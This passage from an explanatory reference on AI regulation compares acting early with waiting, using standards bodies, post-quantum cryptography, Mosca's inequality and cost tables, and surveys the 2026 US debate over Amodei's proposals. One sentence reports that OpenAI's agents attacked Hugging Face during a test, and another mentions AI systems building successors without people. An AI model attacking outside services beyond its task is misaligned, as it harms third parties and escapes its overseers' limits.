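Standards committees are meant to solve this problem, but companies have most of the seats. The human rights group WITNESS joined the European and international committees in March 2026, and its paper *The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written* (2026) describes them as overwhelmingly filled with company representatives. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Ojanen argues that neutral wording can thus hide political choices from elected legislators. Naming a technology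 in a law has the advantage of making parliament return to the subject when the technology changes.

A sensible division would have companies help to design the test and public bodies set the pass mark. Companies know how their systems fail, and a test written without them may measure the wrong thing. The hiring agent's vendor, for example, knows which websites it searches and where it tends to go wrong. But the vendor has no special knowledge of how many wrongful rejections are acceptable, because that is a question about applicants' interests.

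Technical knowledge also exists outside companies. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that government institutes have the expertise to contribute and the standing to bring others together. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* reports that the European AI Office has engaged two consultancies and France's national testing laboratory to develop methods for testing models' cyber capabilities, which the code of practice had not specified. Private firms will still do much of this work, but the regulator can reject it.

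The Commission also has formal and informal ways to influence how the standards bodies work and what they produce, according to *European standardization in flux*. For example, it can refuse to publish a weak standard's reference. But that would leave companies without a standard for longer, so the threat is less effective when the work is already late.

Cofone's practical test for a rule is whether a regulator can use it to judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. Of the three invented hiring rules, only the "appropriately accurate" rule fails this test.

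### OpenAI's proposal for shared standards

Leading developers now want a larger part in writing standards. In September 2026, The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* reported that the three companies were exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers. That body answers to a federal agency, and it would matter a great deal whether an AI version did too.

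A week later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for the United States to lead work on shared international standards. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, these could cover how to measure capabilities, how far AI is automating AI research, how people oversee that research, and how companies report incidents using common severity levels. Exame's *OpenAI pede que os EUA liderem um padrão global* (2026) adds that existing government institutes would do the work, with an American one coordinating, and that each country would decide whether to make the standards law.

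Parts of this proposal would be useful whoever made it. Regulators struggle to compare developers' tests, and a common scale for incidents would help them see whether agents are failing more often. Giving the work to public institutes also partly answers Cofone's objection. But OpenAI has an obvious interest in the result. It emphasises that the standards would not automatically create licences or mandatory approval before release, so in countries that added no law of their own, the developer would still decide when a model was safe enough. OpenAI does support some binding rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, had asked Congress on the company's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability.

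The proposal's reported topics concern the most advanced models and the companies that train them, so a benefits office would still need someone else to decide how many wrongly refused claims are too many.

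## When to act before a change and when to wait

A committee that sets a limit on wrongly refused benefit claims also has to decide when to set it. If it acts before benefits offices buy AI agents, it can only guess how the agents will go wrong. If it waits five years, it will have plenty of evidence, but by then offices may have dismissed the staff who used to read claims and rebuilt their procedures around the agent.

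David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem of when to control a technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change its course easily but do not know what harm it will do. Once they can see the harm, so many jobs, investments and other technologies depend on the technology that any change is slow and expensive. Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma. Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve it. He advised decision-makers to prefer choices whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply.

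### Acting on precaution

Governments adopted the best-known version of the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Under the declaration, they should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

Some AI decisions are irreversible. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, and a claimant who loses her home after her claim is wrongly refused may not get it back. Lawmaking is also slow. CFG's *The closing window for AI governance* points out that the AI Act took more than three years to pass, and warns that AI-accelerated research could make rules obsolete within months. If legislators wait until the harm is obvious, they will have no rule in force for years.

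The argument for acting early is most convincing when the measure is inexpensive and easy to withdraw, such as requiring benefits offices to keep records of every refusal. It is weaker when the measure itself does harm. For example, a ban on AI agents that handle benefits claims would prevent some wrongful refusals but could leave other people waiting months for money they are owed.

### Waiting for evidence and adapting

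AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* argues for patience. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but slowly. New AI methods, products that use them, and adoption of those products move at different speeds, so the largest economic effects should take decades. If that is right, regulators have time to learn from how AI is actually used. Drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make matters worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

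Governments can still prepare while they wait. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends that they treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in itself and make society more resilient to harm nobody predicted. In a benefits system, that could mean paying for studies of agents' errors and keeping an appeals office that can review a refused claim whatever caused the refusal.

Public offices replace their software slowly, so a committee setting standards for AI agents that handle benefits has time to wait. Slow adoption protects less against accidents at the companies that build the models, because these can happen before any customer adopts a model. OpenAI's agents, for instance, attacked Hugging Face during a test.

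### Rules that work in several futures

The third answer is to write a rule that does tolerably well in all the possible futures, instead of trying to predict the most likely one. Xavier's framework for public bodies takes this approach, covering slower, steady and faster progress. Under it, institutions should adopt safeguards now against documented harms, such as fraud, and set trigger points that automatically start stricter controls for harms that may still emerge. They should also classify each use by how easily someone can reverse an error.

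The table tests three invented rules for benefits agents in Xavier's three futures.

| Rule | Progress slows | Progress stays steady | Progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automatic refusals before 2032 | Costs little, since few agents are good enough | Some claimants wait longer than they need to | Offices cannot use agents that make fewer mistakes than staff |
| No rule until studies show harm | Little harm | The rule comes a few years late | The rule comes after the experienced staff have left |
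| Staff redo 1,000 random decisions a month, and automatic refusals stop if more than 20 are wrong | A small cost for little benefit | Works as agents spread | Still works, because the sample need not grow with the number of claims |

The sampling rule does not fail badly in any column, and it produces evidence that the committee can use to revise the rule, although having no rule would be cheaper if progress slows. Its weakness is that it depends on somebody stopping the refusals when the limit is reached, even with a backlog of 50,000 claims. Xavier's framework has the same weakness on a larger scale, and Xavier acknowledges that nobody has tested it.

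Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, suggests treating early safety rules like early software. He argues that mature risk management could take decades to develop, so companies should publish rough commitments, find their flaws and improve them. He wants critics to care more about how often a company revises its commitments and whether it settles the questions it left open than about whether the first version was rigorous. His advice is close to Collingridge's. The history of Anthropic's safety policy shows the risk of this approach, since a company that can easily revise its commitments can also weaken them.

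### Standards for a machine that did not exist

Cryptographers faced a clearer version of the dilemma over whether to act early or wait. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer, a machine that calculates with the quantum states of particles, could break the main methods for exchanging encryption keys and signing documents online. The computer would have to be far larger than any that existed, and for years nobody knew whether anyone could build it.

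NIST decided not to wait, and in December 2016 it invited researchers to submit post-quantum methods, which run on ordinary computers but should resist quantum ones. It accepted 69 of the 82 entries as complete, published them and let experts around the world attack them over several rounds. It chose four in July 2022 and published the first three standards in August 2024: ML-KEM for exchanging keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for digital signatures.

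The process took almost eight years, and the wait was useful. In 2022 a researcher broke Rainbow, one of the finalists, in a weekend on a laptop. Later that year, two other researchers broke SIKE, another leading candidate, in about an hour on a single processor core. If NIST had standardised either method in 2019, companies would have installed protection that an ordinary computer could break. NIST also avoided relying on one kind of mathematics. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use structured lattices, a family of geometric problems, but SLH-DSA does not, and neither does the backup for ML-KEM that NIST picked in 2025.

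By late 2026, migration to post-quantum cryptography was well advanced where companies can update software remotely. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, reported that post-quantum encryption protected 73% of the human traffic reaching its network, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*. Hardware is harder to migrate because many devices check their built-in software with a signature method that nobody can change after purchase. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that buyers who leave out the new protection may later face "costly hardware replacement", in a statement quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026).

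On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on some of the mathematics behind the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Unreleased Claude models had helped to find it. According to the company's explanation, quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), the attack beats earlier methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses and is dramatically slower at real sizes. Anthropic still considers the two standards among the strongest available, but the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

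Two days later, the NSA told operators of national security systems to migrate to the same standards faster. This was still reasonable because the older methods have a known fatal weakness and the new ones only a possible one. The NSA also wants systems to support cryptographic agility, the ability to replace one algorithm with another quickly. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists the practical requirements, which include spare memory and processing power so that a device could be updated if the standard it was built for proved flawed.

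### Mosca's inequality

The NSA could call for haste even though it and two other agencies had found no immediate, widespread threat. Michele Mosca, a Canadian cryptographer, gave the reason in a short formula. An organisation should act now if:

x + y > z

x is the number of years an organization's data must stay safe, y is the number of years the organization needs to migrate, and z is the number of years until someone can break the old encryption. x matters because an attacker can copy encrypted data today and read it later. According to Coin Insider, the NSA warned that adversaries are already doing this.

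Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 25 years, needs 8 years to migrate to quantum-resistant encryption, and expects that in 20 years a quantum computer will be large enough to break its current encryption. The secrecy and migration periods add up to 33 years, so the hospital should have started 13 years ago. A shop with the same migration time and forecast, but whose order data matters for only one year, has a total of 9 years and can wait 11 years to start.

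The formula is useful even when z is very uncertain. In 2015 Mosca estimated a one in seven chance that a quantum computer would break a common form of encryption by 2026, and a one in two chance by 2031. No one has publicly done it yet. But the hospital did not need a better forecast, because it would have to act whether such a computer was 5 or 30 years away.

### The same sum for an AI standard

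Mosca's inequality can be adapted to AI standards. The adaptation is this reference's own reasoning, and its figures are invented. Let S be the service life of a product bought under the current standard, R the time it takes to revise the standard, and T the time until a technical change makes the standard too weak. If the committee starts revising today, offices can still buy products under the old text until year R, and the last of those products stay in use until year R + S. The committee should therefore start now if:

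S + R > T

Suppose benefits offices keep an agent for five years, a revision takes three, and the committee expects human review to stop working in four.

| Arrangement | S | R | S + R | Compared with T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract and revision | 5 | 3 | 8 | Four years late |
| Faster revision | 5 | 1 | 6 | Two years late |
| Offices must update safeguards within a year | 1 | 3 | 4 | Just in time |
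| Both | 1 | 1 | 2 | Two years to spare |

In this example, making products easy to update helps more than speeding up the committee. Easy updating is equivalent to cryptographic agility, and an office can require it in a purchase contract without waiting for a standards body. If the change might come at any time between two and eight years from now, only the last arrangement would be in time for every possible date.

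The comparison with encryption is limited because cryptographers knew which attack to prepare for, but not when it would come. A committee setting AI standards may be wrong about both the timing and the kind of change, and the inequality does not help it decide what the revised standard should require.

### When early protection pays

A committee also has to compare costs. Suppose protecting claimants early costs 10, in millions of euros, and correcting the problem after the change costs 100. If the chance of the change is p, waiting costs 100p on average. Acting early is cheaper when:

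100p > 10, so p > 10%

This assumes that the early safeguard works. Suppose instead there is a chance q that the committee picks the wrong one. It then has to spend L on removing the safeguard, and if the change comes, it still pays the full 100. The average cost of acting early rises to 10 + q(L + 100p), and acting early is cheaper only when:

p > (10 + qL) / (100 × (1 − q))

| Chance that the safeguard is wrong | Break-even if removal costs 10 | Break-even if removal costs 40 |
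|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 15% | 23% |
| 50% | 30% | 60% |
| 70% | 57% | Never |

When a technical change has a 40% chance of happening, a safeguard that is as likely to be wrong as right can still be worth trying if it would be easy to remove. If removing it would be difficult, the committee should wait.

A regulator could also prepare without imposing anything, by drafting the rule, choosing the tests and training a few auditors. Suppose this costs 2 and reduces the cost of a late correction from 100 to 40. If the full safeguard is certain to work, preparing has the lowest expected cost when the chance of the change is between about 3% and 20%. If there is a 20% chance that the safeguard is wrong, and removing it costs 40, that range widens to between 3% and 80%. Doubt about the safeguard is therefore more a reason to prepare than to do nothing.

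These results depend heavily on the loss from acting late. If it were 1,000 instead of 100, a safeguard that was certain to work would be worthwhile at a probability of just 1%. Advocates can justify almost any early rule by assuming a large enough disaster, so they should provide evidence for the size of the loss as much as for the probability.

### What the critics get right

Forecasting errors do not always affect the decision to act before a change. Critics of early rules doubt that anyone can forecast the change, and both expert panels and trend lines have been wrong. But if the break-even probability, above which acting early is worthwhile, is 10%, a forecaster who says 20% and one who says 60% both recommend acting. If the break-even is 30%, they disagree, and the committee needs to know who is right.

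Lock-in is a more serious concern. CFG wants governments to act quickly, but it also worries that the AI Act was premature and may tie institutions to an approach that does not suit how AI develops. Legislators have since shown that they can amend the Act. Colorado went further with its own law, the first comprehensive state AI law, which it passed in 2024, postponed to 30 June 2026, and then replaced six weeks before it was due to apply. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the new law as based on notifying the people affected, and quotes a privacy group's complaint that it drops important testing requirements.

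Colorado's reversal suggests that lawmakers can undo an early AI law fairly quickly. But companies did not know which version to prepare for, and Mondaq advised them that spring to plan for both. The reversal also left no evidence of whether the original duties would have reduced discrimination in hiring.

According to Mondaq, the reasons for the change included compliance costs for small businesses and school districts, and fears that companies would leave the state. Many of these costs are fixed, so they take a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $50,000 assessment takes 5% of the revenue of a hiring vendor that earns $1 million a year, but 0.005% for one that earns $1 billion. Rules for the most advanced models can more easily avoid burdening small companies. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's proposal of June 2026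 covered only developers that exceed a compute threshold and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Similar thresholds would not work for hiring tools, because a small vendor's tool can reject as many people as a large vendor's.

People on both sides of the debate fear regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, argues that mandatory testing would make developers queue for approval and would protect established companies. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article, quotes him calling the idea a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Sacks has a financial interest, since his investment firm holds stakes in many AI companies. Two researchers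 at the AI Futures Project fear nearly the opposite. They expect regulators who cannot reliably judge a model's dangers to approve it anyway, and developers to carry on as before with official approval.

### Amodei's proposals and the White House's objections

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a plan for early rules on 30 November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes stopping AI development, because authoritarian states might then build it first and because he believes companies can build it safely. But he wants it to slow down. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes his five principles for a law that would cover only the leading developers:

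1. Developers assess risks when they start training a new model or using it internally, as well as at release.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
4. A developer waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work.
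5. Regulators block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people. If a company produces a new model every six months, a wait of 60 to 90 days removes a third to a half of the time each model could spend working on the next. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. On the same six-month schedule, that would remove about 8% of the time. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

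The fifth principle has the same gap as many early rules. Amodei suggests no capability levels and leaves an expert agency to set them. This makes the law easier to correct later, but nobody can yet tell how strict it would be. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports audited risk reports but doubts that anyone knows how to write a requirement that an unwilling company could not game. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, a researcher at the non-profit CivAI objects that the plan is too weak because nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI agrees with many of the proposals but notes that the one federal bill Anthropic had backed would have limited both state laws and the government's power to block models.

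President Trump had rejected new guardrails in September, after Amodei's first essay on the subject. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*, he argued mainly that the government already has strong criminal and regulatory powers over AI companies, that more restrictions would damage a growing industry, and that China would benefit. The administration has acted against individual companies without a new AI law. The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026) mentions a temporary ban on one of Anthropic's more advanced models. But such powers work only if officials learn of a danger in time, and Amodei's first three principles are mostly meant to ensure that they do.

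The White House has opposed even modest early rules. In February it told Utah's senate that a Republican's bill on advanced models was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill would mainly have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. But officials disagree among themselves. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that the chief of staff and the treasury secretary pressed for more scrutiny, while Sacks and the heads of Meta and Nvidia urged light regulation.

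The same administration has been willing to act early on encryption. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order to speed up the move to post-quantum methods, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The danger in that case was well defined, and NIST had already published the safeguards. For advanced AI, the two sides disagree about how likely the danger is, which safeguards would work, and how far a delay would set the United States back in competition with China. The break-even example leaves out this competitive setback, which seems to outweigh the other considerations for the president.

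Democrats will control Congress from January 2027. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists federal safety standards, continuous outside evaluation and mandatory incident reports among the leading proposals, but reports no consensus on what a final law should contain. Any bill would also have to survive a presidential veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees this as an opening for light regulation.

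Congress also has to decide whether states can set stricter rules than federal law. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would bar states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. A November proposal from one of the bill's sponsors would let stricter state laws stand, and Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum. If Congress sets a maximum instead and chooses the wrong safeguard, no state can try a better one on those three subjects until Congress changes the law.
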